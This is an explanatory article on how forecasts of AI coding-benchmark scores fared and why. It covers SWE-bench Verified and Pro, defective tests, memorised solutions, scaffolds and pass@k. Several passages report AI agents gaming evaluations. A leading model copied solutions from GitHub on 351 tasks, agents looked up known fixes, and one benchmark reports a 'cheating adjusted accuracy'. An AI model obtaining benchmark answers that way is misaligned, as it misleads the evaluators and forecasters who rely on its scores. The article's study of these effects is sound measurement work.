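The formula overstates the uncertainty in some comparisons. Every system attempts the same problems, so an easy selection raises all the scores. Rerunning a system on the same problems should also change its score by less than 1.8 points.

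In May 2026, Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* gave 2026 an 82% chance. By mid-June, Claude Fable 5 led the rankings with 95.0%, exactly the threshold, according to Digital Applied (2026). That is equivalent to solving 475 of 500 problems, and one fewer would have made it 94.8%. A question with a deadline of 30 June might have depended on that one problem, but the year did not, because Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% in July, as reported in DataNorth AI's *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic*.

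### What forecasters expected

AI Digest's 2025 survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025 and answered questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology. Of the 421 respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, according to Epoch AI, and most of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of respondents saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

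Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%. The result was 80.9%, which Claude Opus 4.5 scored in November 2025. The closest rival listed in *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025) scored 77.9%. The forecast was too high by about four standard errors, which is too much to explain by chance in which problems were included.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made a bolder forecast, which came from a small team rather than a survey. According to the team's own review, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the team expected the SWE-bench score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The score rose by 2.5 points instead of 13, about a fifth of the expected gain. The team estimated that progress across all its numerical predictions ran at about 65% of the forecast pace, so SWE-bench was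 one of its worse misses.

Smaller groups forecast the same year-end score. Metaculus and Manifold each had a question titled *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*. The Metaculus question copied the survey question, and a Harvard student group ran a separate version on Metaculus. Traders could bet on the Manifold question, which for a time also had a version with cash prizes.

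| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Date of forecast | People | Prediction (result: 80.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | 421 in the whole survey | Median 88% |
| Metaculus, survey question | December 2024 | 5 | Median 79.8%, middle half 74.5–85.4% |
| Metaculus, Harvard group | February 2025 | 10 | Median 94.2%, middle half 90.5–96.9% |
| Manifold, cash prizes | February 2025 | 15 | 24% chance of 75–85%, 58% chance of more |
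| Manifold, play money | October 2025 | 51 | 59% chance of 75–85%, 36% chance of more |

The five Metaculus forecasters came closest, but that may have been luck because the groups were so small. The play-money traders' forecast is more informative because they still gave a 36% chance to a score above 85% with less than three months to go.

The survey's miss looks smaller when measured in time. The best score passed the survey's forecast of 88% a little over three months late, when Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026. The same result passed *AI 2027*'s forecast of 85% about nine months late. On Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), 13 forecasters gave a median date of September 2025. The actual date was seven months later, but within the middle half of their distribution (March 2025 to July 2026).

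### Why the forecasts were too high

Survey respondents gave several reasons for expecting a high score. Some thought reasoning models were especially suited to SWE-bench problems, and others thought companies would tune their models to a benchmark they often advertised. Some also argued that benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling.

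Forecasters were right to expect progress to slow. GPT-4o had scored 33.2% in August 2024 and the record was about 62% in December, a pace that would have taken the score past 100% by the following June. Forecasters had to guess where the slowdown would come, and many chose a point near 90%. Progress slowed before that, and according to OpenAI, the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months.

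Scores rose again after the slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 13 points more two months later. In a discussion of *Claude Mythos system card preview*, one commenter said they had shelved an analysis of SWE-bench scores because the scores had seemed to level off well below 100%. A forecaster who had fitted an S-curve to the 2025 scores could easily have made the same mistake.

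Defective problems could also have kept scores down. One Manifold trader reasoned that the best score would probably end up above 90% if 3% of the problems were faulty, and below 90% if 7% were. Brand and Denain examined 40 problems that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. They estimated from this that 5–10% of the whole set was faulty, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. Epoch AI also found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in its own tests. On these figures, defects cannot explain a best score of 81%.

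OpenAI's 2026 audit, however, found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 hard problems, or about 82. If these had all been impossible, the highest possible score would have been about 84%, and Claude Opus 4.5 would have nearly reached it. Yet Mythos Preview's later score implies that it failed only about 30 problems, so it must have solved at least 50 of the 82. Models can evidently solve some faulty problems, particularly if they have memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one, it recalled an unstated requirement from Django's release notes. The faults probably slowed progress in 2025, and some of the later gains may come from memorization.

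The timing of o3's announcement better explains the survey's miss. OpenAI announced the model, with a score of 71.7%, in December 2024, while the survey was open. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) say in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they excluded this score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem. The survey accepted only single attempts, since a working programmer cannot try five patches against hidden tests and keep the one that passes. Under that rule, the record was 62% in December and reached 70% only by the following May.

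A respondent who started from o3's 71.7% and expected a gain of about 16 points would have forecast 88%. The same gain from 62% would have given 78%, within three points of the result. Respondents may not have reasoned this way, and Epoch AI notes that some of the lower forecasts started from an even older record of 55%. But *AI 2027* also started from 72%, and its forecast was too high as well.

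The median forecast on the survey's Cybench question was too low, which also fits this explanation. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, because they did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1. The median forecast of 62% implied a gain of 27 points. Adding the same gain to 45% gives 72%, which would have halved the 20-point error. Cybench has only 40 problems, so the standard error of the final score of 82% is about 6 points, and chance could account for part of the remaining error.

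When the survey closed, the figures provided to forecasters also left more room for improvement on Cybench (65 points) than on SWE-bench (less than 30). Respondents expected companies to promote their SWE-bench scores and to keep quiet about Cybench, which pushed the two forecasts in opposite directions.

SWE-bench was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was too high. The forecasts for RE-Bench and the mathematics test FrontierMath were almost exact, and the one for OSWorld, a test of computer use, was about 13 points too low. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who placed third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high and her revenue forecast much too low. Epoch AI advises forecasters not to change their views much in response to the SWE-bench result. That seems right for benchmarks in general, but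 the result is a reason to check how many attempts were allowed for the starting score.

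## How coding benchmarks named in forecasts are retired and replaced

Many forecast questions stay open for longer than SWE-bench Verified or its suggested replacement, SWE-bench Pro, lasted. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026, eighteen months after publishing the benchmark. The record was then 80.9%, and forecast questions about when it would reach 90% and 95% were still open. OpenAI advised other companies to use the newer SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July.

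### What OpenAI found in the old set

OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark problems caused the slow progress of late 2025. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI counted 59.4% of the 138 problems as defective, and these were extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable human or model.

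In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they accepted only solutions written in one particular way. In one problem, a user wanted a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to read type hints, which are notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' solution added a function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import a function of that name. The user's report doesn't mention the name, so a patch that does everything the user wanted but has no function with that name fails before the tests check anything.

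In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. The developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three reported bugs in one pull request, but the SWE-bench problem based on it describes only the third. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems whose tests o3, a strong model, did not reliably pass. The model reliably passed the tests on the other 362 problems, so the defect rate for the whole set must be much lower.

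### How much the models remembered

To check for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on every problem in the set. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem's description, human solution and tests, and let it vary its approach over 15 turns. One judge model graded how much each tested model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts had not disclosed too much.

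All three models recalled some solutions. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new pattern that Django uses to check usernames, with the exact line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. However, OpenAI published examples rather than a count, and a model that can recite a fix when asked does not necessarily rely on it when solving the problem.

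*BenchChecker* (2026) gives a rough estimate of the effect on scores by removing problems identified as contaminated and recalculating the scores of the ten leading entries. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, which would take a score of 75% down to about 66%. On problems estimated to take one to four hours, all ten entries' scores fell by more than 20%. Some of the drop may come from a change in the mix of problems, but its size is plausible, since the 31 nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points on their own.

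Other evidence of contamination is harder to interpret. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Liang and colleagues found that models could name the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench problems and up to 53% of the time on problems from elsewhere. But *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that OpenAI selected the Verified problems for their clear descriptions, which may make the right file easier to guess. The audit found that many problems were exposed to contamination, but it confirmed fewer cases of actual contamination.

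*Cross-Context Verification* proposes giving a model the same problem in several separate sessions. A memorised fix should be the same every time, while fresh reasoning should vary. The method would probably work best on long solutions, since a one-line fix may look the same however a model arrives at it.

### Scores above the ceiling

The roughly 82 defective problems limit a system with no memory of the answers to a score of

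(500 − 82)/500 = 83.6%

AI Digest's respondents had expected 88%, or 440 problems, which is 22 more than this limit allows.

By September 2026 the best score was 97.0%, by Claude Opus 5 in tests run by Vals AI, a company that tests many models with the same simple scaffold. The model solved 485 of the 500 problems, which must have included at least 67 of the 82 or so that OpenAI had judged defective. Sixteen models in Vals AI's results scored above 83.6%, which is about the highest score possible without solving any of the defective problems.

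The obvious explanation for a model creating get_annotation is that it remembers the solution, but OpenAI accepts that some models might think of doing so without having seen it. A model that knows a project's naming habits is more likely to guess such a name. An agent may also find the answer during the test, because a project's later history contains the fix. Epoch AI deletes that history and blocks network access to prevent this.

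OpenAI's engineers may also have judged some problems too harshly. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the set was faulty, which puts the ceiling at 90–95%, but 97.0% is above that too.

GPT-5.5 solved 50% of the 42 problems estimated to take one to four hours, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 98%. The jump may partly reflect memorization, because *BenchChecker* found the largest effects of contamination in this group. But these problems also left the most room for real improvement, so the scores do not show how much of the jump came from memorization and how much from skill.

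The scores that Anthropic published for its own models, collected by R&D World (2026), are some evidence of skill. Mythos 5, Fable 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 rank in the same order on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, so memorization of the older set is unlikely to explain all of the newer models' lead. A forecaster can reasonably use a score above 84% to help rank models, but not as an estimate of the share of problems a model could solve from the issue and the code alone.

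### What a maintainer would accept

In METR's maintainer review, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. METR also expressed this result as time horizons, the task lengths at which each model succeeds half the time. It took the developers' estimates of how long each problem would take a person and fitted a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but about 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. GPT-5's fell from 39 minutes to 2 and Claude Opus 4's from 35 minutes to 4, so GPT-5 ranked above Claude Opus 4 on the tests but below it in the maintainers' review.

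The time horizon shrinks much more than the pass rate because success rates in this set fall only slowly as tasks get longer. Lowering a nearly flat curve slightly moves the point where it crosses 50% a long way. METR cautions that its estimates extrapolate beyond a narrow range of task lengths, but it considers the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments solid.

One of METR's smaller checks seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. If faulty tests were as common among hard problems as OpenAI reports, one might expect more such cases. But METR did not choose the patches at random, and a maintainer may reject a working patch for its style. The check is a reason to treat the 84% ceiling as approximate.

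### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro came out in September 2025. The data company Scale AI built it from larger changes to a wider range of software (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). It has 1,865 tasks from 41 code bases, and the average solution changes 107 lines in four files. When an issue was vague, experts added the missing requirements instead of discarding the issue.

Scale AI divided the tasks into a public set of 731, a held-out set of 858 and a private set of 276 drawn from the code of 18 start-ups. The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale Labs argues on its *SWE-Bench Pro* page that this makes companies less likely to train on the code. The licences are only a legal deterrent, since anyone can still download the code.

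GPT-5 first led the public set with 23.3%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.1. On the private set, GPT-5 scored 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8%. The best public score rose to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise came from changes in test conditions, as Scale's own leaderboard later listed GPT-5 at 41.8%, about 18 points above its original score.

When OpenAI recommended switching from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to Pro, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Problems with Pro's scoring soon emerged.

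In May 2026, Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, published an audit of the test's grading. It ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 randomly chosen tasks, then had an AI judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the official tests had accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones. Datacurve's website rounds these to 8% and 25%.

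If those rates held for the whole benchmark, a system that always wrote correct code would score only 76%, and one that never did would score 8.5%. The record score of 80.3% is above that estimated maximum, much as happened on Verified. Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result, and 30 tasks is a small sample, but OpenAI reached similar figures.

OpenAI's audit covered all 731 public tasks, and an automated filter flagged 286. AI agents examined the code and ran the tests, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the company's recommendation. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates the retraction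 to 8 July.

Some of these faults raise scores, unlike those OpenAI described in Verified. The agents judged that 4.1% of the tasks were faulty mainly because their tests let incomplete work pass. If the other broken tasks were all impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 77%, close to the figure from Datacurve's audit. The engineers put the share of lenient tests higher, at 9.4%.

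A separate audit of 100 random tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address.

Agents can also look up solutions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, compared ordinary SWE-bench Pro scores with scores under a stricter setup that limited access to known fixes. gmagazine reports that Claude Opus 4.6's score changed by less than a point, while Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7. If better agents are better at finding the answers, what a benchmark measures can change even when its tasks stay the same.

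In February 2026, Scale AI removed some unit tests from *SWE-Bench Pro*, including outdated ones that required the year to be 2025, according to the code's update notes. Scores from before and after the change therefore come from slightly different tests under the same name.

### Newer replacements

Several newer benchmarks use tasks that have no published solution. Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 such tasks across 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, its authors wrote each task from scratch, never sent the solution to the project, and wrote a checker for each task that tests what the program does rather than how its code looks. Datacurve's James Shi said at a 2026 conference that the benchmark typically has one task per project (AI Engineer, 2026), which makes familiarity with any one project less useful. In Datacurve's own audit, DeepSWE's checkers accepted 0.3% of wrong solutions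 and rejected 1.1% of correct ones.

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) took similar precautions with 100 tasks written by practising engineers and kept 76 of them private. For nearly half of the tasks, the engineers also wrote lazy, deceptive or alternative solutions to check that the grader classified them correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3%, but the scoring gives partial credit, so this is not the share of tasks it completed. Pigott chose tasks that were difficult for current models, so later models may gain a few points just because their weaknesses differ from those of the models used to select the tasks.

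Real-SWE uses private code licensed from companies, for work such as billing and tax calculations. The best result in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) is 38.8%, from Claude Fable 5.1. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so the standard error from the choice of tasks could be as large as 15 percentage points, which is too large for a forecasting question with a narrow threshold.

Senior SWE-Bench adds a judgement of code quality to the usual tests, which addresses part of the problem that METR found. In July, GPT-5.5 led on tests alone with 56.8%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 46.5%. When the score also included quality, Fable 5 led by 29.1% to 15.9%, as Ehrenberg (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*. The answer to a question about which company will lead this benchmark would therefore depend on which score the question uses.

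Two other variants stay closer to the original SWE-bench. SWE-bench Multilingual extends it to languages other than Python. In May 2026 Cursor reported a score of 79.8% for Composer 2.5, according to Digital Applied (2026), but the score dropped by 7.5 points under the stricter setup in Cursor's later study. SWE-bench Live adds recent issues over time to limit contamination from training data. Because its tasks change, a forecast question about it has to name a particular version.

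Replacements can also change quickly. FrontierSWE was already in its second version in September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page describes it as a benchmark of 34 very long tasks, each with a 20-hour budget.

| Benchmark | Introduced | First top score | Latest top score | Dropped or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, full set | 2023 | 1.96% (Claude 2) | 29.4% (end of 2024) | August 2024: OpenAI publishes a screened subset |
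| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | 97.0% (Claude Opus 5, September 2026) | February 2026: OpenAI stops reporting it; later archived by Vals AI |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | September 2025 | 23.3% (GPT-5) | 80.3% (Mythos 5, June 2026) | May 2026: Datacurve's audit; July 2026: OpenAI retracts its recommendation |
| Real-SWE | September 2026 | 38.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) | Same | None found |
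| ExpertCrowd-SWE | November 2026 | 67.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Same | None found |

The scores in each row come from different scaffolds, so they don't show precise trends. The dates are more reliable. OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified after 18 months and withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro ten months after it appeared.

### What happens to open questions

A question writer whose benchmark loses support can keep the old test, switch to another or annul the question, and that choice can decide the answer. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench*, a question about 2024, did not say which set of problems would count. The creator asked traders whether to specify SWE-bench Verified, saying the full set would apply if a majority opposed the change, and the market resolved No.

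That answer fits scores on the full set, where Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) resolved at 29.4%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2024 was about 62.2%, according to Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, so switching to Verified would have changed the answer to Yes.

Metaculus did make the switch on another question, *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), whose title now includes the note "Edit: Verified version". The edit clarified the question, but it left people who had forecast on the full set with forecasts on an easier test.

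Annulling a question avoids that unfairness, but the forecast is lost. Metaculus opened *When will models hit 97.5% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) in September 2024 and annulled it that November. The page shows no reason, and OpenAI's audit came more than a year later. If the question had stayed open, it would now be awkward to resolve, because a single run needs 488 solved problems to pass 97.5%, the best in Vals AI's results is 485, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark.

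Keeping the old test worked better for Manifold's question about what year a system would reach 95% on SWE-bench Verified. Under its rules, the evidence can be a paper, an official leaderboard entry or "another credible source", so the question did not depend on OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5's score in June 2026 seems to settle it. According to the market's description, 95% would imply performance close to or above that of strong human engineers on everyday bug-fixing, but the score no longer supports that conclusion after the audit and METR's review.

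Rules for missing data can also produce misleading results. Manifold's market on the top Verified score in 2025 would have used the 2024 figure if nobody had reported a new one. If laboratories had dropped the benchmark a year earlier, the market would have shown no progress, however much the models had improved.

A similar problem could affect Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027?* In May 2026, traders gave an 83% chance to a score of 80% or more and a 3% chance to a score in the sixties. The market resolves on Scale's public leaderboard, where the top score in October was still 61.5%, although Anthropic had reported 80.3% in June. If Scale adds no higher score before January, the market will resolve to a score in the sixties.

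## Which scaffolds, attempts and budgets count toward a score

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro in two scaffolds. The model scored 50.5% in Terminus-2, which gives it only a command line, and 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. All three figures could be correct, but a forecast question asking whether GPT-5.4 could solve at least 55% of the tasks would resolve Yes using OpenAI's figure and No using either CAIS figure.

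A benchmark score depends on the model, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the inference budget, which is the computing, time or money the system may use on a task. A forecasting question that names only the benchmark can therefore have several correct answers.

### One success in k attempts

A model's output is partly random, so it may fail a problem once and solve it on the next try. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave a formula for estimating it. The tester runs the system n times on a problem, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. Then

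pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no success. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Suppose a system succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. Its pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, 21 contain only failures, so its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%.

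Chen and colleagues show that the formula's estimates are correct on average over many sets of runs. They also show that treating 30% as the exact success rate, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, produces estimates that are too low on average. A single estimate from the formula can still be far off with only ten runs, and Chen and colleagues used 200 per problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the formula assumes independent runs, so it would not apply to an agent that reads notes on its earlier failures.

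A system's pass@5 can't be calculated from its pass@1 alone. If a system has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@5 is 97%. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the others, both scores are 50%. AI Digest's organisers understood o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified to be the best of five attempts, and they could not have calculated a single-attempt score from that number alone.

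The number of attempts also affects how accurate *AI 2027*'s forecast of 85% by mid-2025 looks. AI Futures Project graded it against 74.5%, but in May 2025 OpenAI had reported 83.86% for its codex-1 model at pass@8, which would make the forecast nearly right. The forecast started from 72%, probably o3's score. If that was a best-of-five result, grading against 74.5% is too harsh, because it compares a multiple-attempt starting score with a single-attempt final score. Grading against the pass@8 score is too generous, though by less.

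### Choosing an answer without the hidden tests

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes the benchmark's hidden tests. A programmer fixing a new bug has no such tests to identify a correct attempt, so she needs a selector, a method of choosing one attempt using only the information available at the time.

Chen and colleagues measured how the number of attempts and the method of choosing among them changed a model's score on 164 short Python problems. A version of Codex, then the name of an OpenAI model, solved 37.7% of them with one attempt each. They then had it write 100 programs per problem and submitted the one to which the model assigned the highest average log probability, which raised the score to 44.5%. When a problem counted as solved if any of the 100 programs passed the tests, the score was 77.5%. Choosing by log probability therefore gained about 7 of the 40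 points that perfect selection would have added.

A system can also select by majority vote, answering several times and submitting the most common answer. This is easy in mathematics, where correct answers usually match. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a coding system has to run the programs on sample inputs and group those that give the same outputs.

Voting can also make a system worse. For the system that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, voting selects a correct program if the seven failures all give different outputs. But if four of the failures give the same wrong output, voting selects that output, even though pass@5 is still 92%.

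AI labs often also announce a higher score that relies on several attempts. In May 2025 Anthropic reported such a score for Claude Sonnet 4, 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The single-attempt record did not pass 80% until Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November. A forecasting question about when AI would reach 80% could therefore have resolved in either month.

### How much the scaffold changes

Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects similar cases and reports that six leading models differed by only 4.9 points on SWE-bench Pro when they all used the same standard scaffold.

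*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found smaller effects in a controlled experiment that ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For the same model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by at most 8 percentage points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points | Source |
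|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | SWE-bench Verified | 62.3% | 70.2%, custom scaffold | 7.9 | Brand and Denain |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified | 33%, Epoch AI's tools | 57.6%, Agentless | 24.6 | Brand and Denain |
| Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent | xAI's own scaffold | 14–16 | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.1% | 57.8% | 5.7 | Vats and Golev |
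| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro | 50.5%, Terminus-2 | 54.7%, Codex | 4.2 | CAIS |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-bench Pro | 37.4%, Terminus-2 | 52.1%, Codex | 14.7 | CAIS |

The largest gaps probably reflect a poor fit between model and tools. In Epoch AI's 2025 tests, some models often could not call the scaffold's tools correctly, and each such run counted as a failure. Companies also tune their models for particular scaffolds. Epoch AI finds that weaker models are affected most. The GPT-5.4 results fit this pattern, since the small nano version lost more than three times as many points as the full model when the scaffold changed from Codex to the bare command line.

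The choice of scaffold can also change which company's model scores higher. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 56.7% to 50.5% with the Terminus-2 scaffold, but GPT-5.4 won by 57.7% to 53.4% in the companies' own reports. *Position* (2026) argues that comparing two leaderboard scores means comparing two systems, since the model is only one component of each.

Internet access also affects a model's score. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the original benchmark and reduced it from 731 tasks to 642. They found that a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 had added almost 16 percentage points to its score on the original benchmark. The new version blocks all network access except the connection to the model.

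Other testers leave the network open and correct the score afterwards. Google DeepMind reports a "cheating adjusted accuracy" for Terminal-Bench 4.1 of 65.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 65.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. The gap is so small that the adjustment could determine which model ranks first.

### Epoch AI's settings

Even a single-attempt score depends on many choices. In Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified, the model takes one action at a time, sees the result, and gets a reminder of its remaining budget. It has a command line and two file-editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Epoch instructs it not to change the tests, because without this instruction a sensible reorganisation of the code could fail them.

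Each attempt may use 2 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) plus 20 million that the model rereads from a cache. A model that exceeds either limit must submit its work as it stands. Epoch AI has seen this happen only when something had gone badly wrong, such as a model getting stuck in a loop, so the limits do not affect most scores.

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI replaced the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits. It retested key models, and their scores rose significantly. Its default chart now leaves out the older results. A day later, Epoch AI added Claude Code and Codex as alternative scaffolds, so its site can list more than one score for the same model.

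The 16 problems that Epoch AI leaves out matter much less. Some need network access and others have conflicting software dependencies. Leaving them out would lower GPT-5 mini's score on the benchmark developers' own leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solves all of the other 484 problems and none of these.

Companies have also tested models on subsets of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Anthropic later fixed the remaining problems and used all 500. A trader on Manifold's SWE-bench Verified market cited OpenAI's subset as a sign of a low-quality benchmark. A score of 75% on 477 problems could be anywhere from about 72% to 76% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 the model solved, but this matters only if a question's threshold falls inside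 that range.

### The 2025 RE-Bench question

METR built RE-Bench to measure how far AI can automate AI research. Two of its seven tasks are to make code run faster, three are to reduce a model's prediction error, and two are to raise a win rate. The median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours, and an expert at the 90th percentile scored 1.22.

The best AI score at the end of 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.61. According to Binksmith and colleagues, the model made 128 separate half-hour attempts at each task, and METR kept the best. o1-preview scored 0.60 with 16 two-hour attempts.

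AI Digest's 2025 survey asked respondents to predict the best score on the seven tasks by the end of the year. The rules, reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, allow any AI system that "operates within realistic deployment constraints" and has no unfair advantage over the human experts, such as internet access if the humans had none. The system's computing may not cost more than a human would be paid for equally good work.

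The survey's RE-Bench question allows pass@k because the human experts could also see their scores as they worked. The SWE-bench question has the same rules, except that it does not allow pass@k.

The RE-Bench question resolved at 1.13, from Gemini 3 Pro. The scores come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which describes 16 two-hour attempts at each task. Google ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew samples of 16 and took the best result in each sample. It used the average on one task, where the agent cannot see its score and so cannot tell which attempt was best.

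Google left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access, so the organisers resolved a question about all seven using the other five. If the score of 1.13 is a simple average of those five, averaging 0 on the missing two would have lowered the overall score to 0.81, and averaging 1.5 would have raised it to 1.24. The overall score would have stayed between 1.0 and 1.2 only if the missing two had averaged between about 0.7 and 1.4. That is plausible, but the median forecast of 1.1 looks so accurate partly because the organisers accepted an incomplete test.

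Epoch AI also notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if they had been tested. Forecasters had to predict which models would be tested as well as how good they would be. Smaller groups did worse at this than the survey respondents. On Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024), the estimate from 16 forecasters was 0.933. A cash-prize version of the Manifold market closed early, in February 2025, when six traders gave the correct range a 20% chance.

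Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was still substantially below its alert threshold for automating AI research. The model's agents had 32 hours per task in total and each human had eight, so the score of 1.13 does not mean that the model was better than the median expert in the same time.

### Spending limits

A spending limit based on wages rises with the quality of the work. Claude's score of 0.61 cost about $1,300 in computing, and the median expert's score of 0.66 cost about $1,500. The best of eight human runs scored 1.27 and cost about $10,000, so a system that matched it could spend far more under the rule. Compliance is hard to check because Google's description of its RE-Bench method specifies hours rather than dollars, so someone would have to estimate both the computing bill and the equivalent wages.

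The Manifold market on Codeforces contests sets a fixed limit of $80 per contest, because its creator did not want to count massive computations like AlphaCode's that "may as well be equivalent to a large team of humans". OpenAI's method for o3 would probably have exceeded that limit, since o3 wrote 1,162 programs per problem and $80 would allow just over one cent for each program in a six-problem contest.

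The same $80 buys more attempts as computing gets cheaper, so a system's result can improve without a better model. That is a problem if the question is meant to track models, but appropriate if the forecaster wants to know what people can afford to use.

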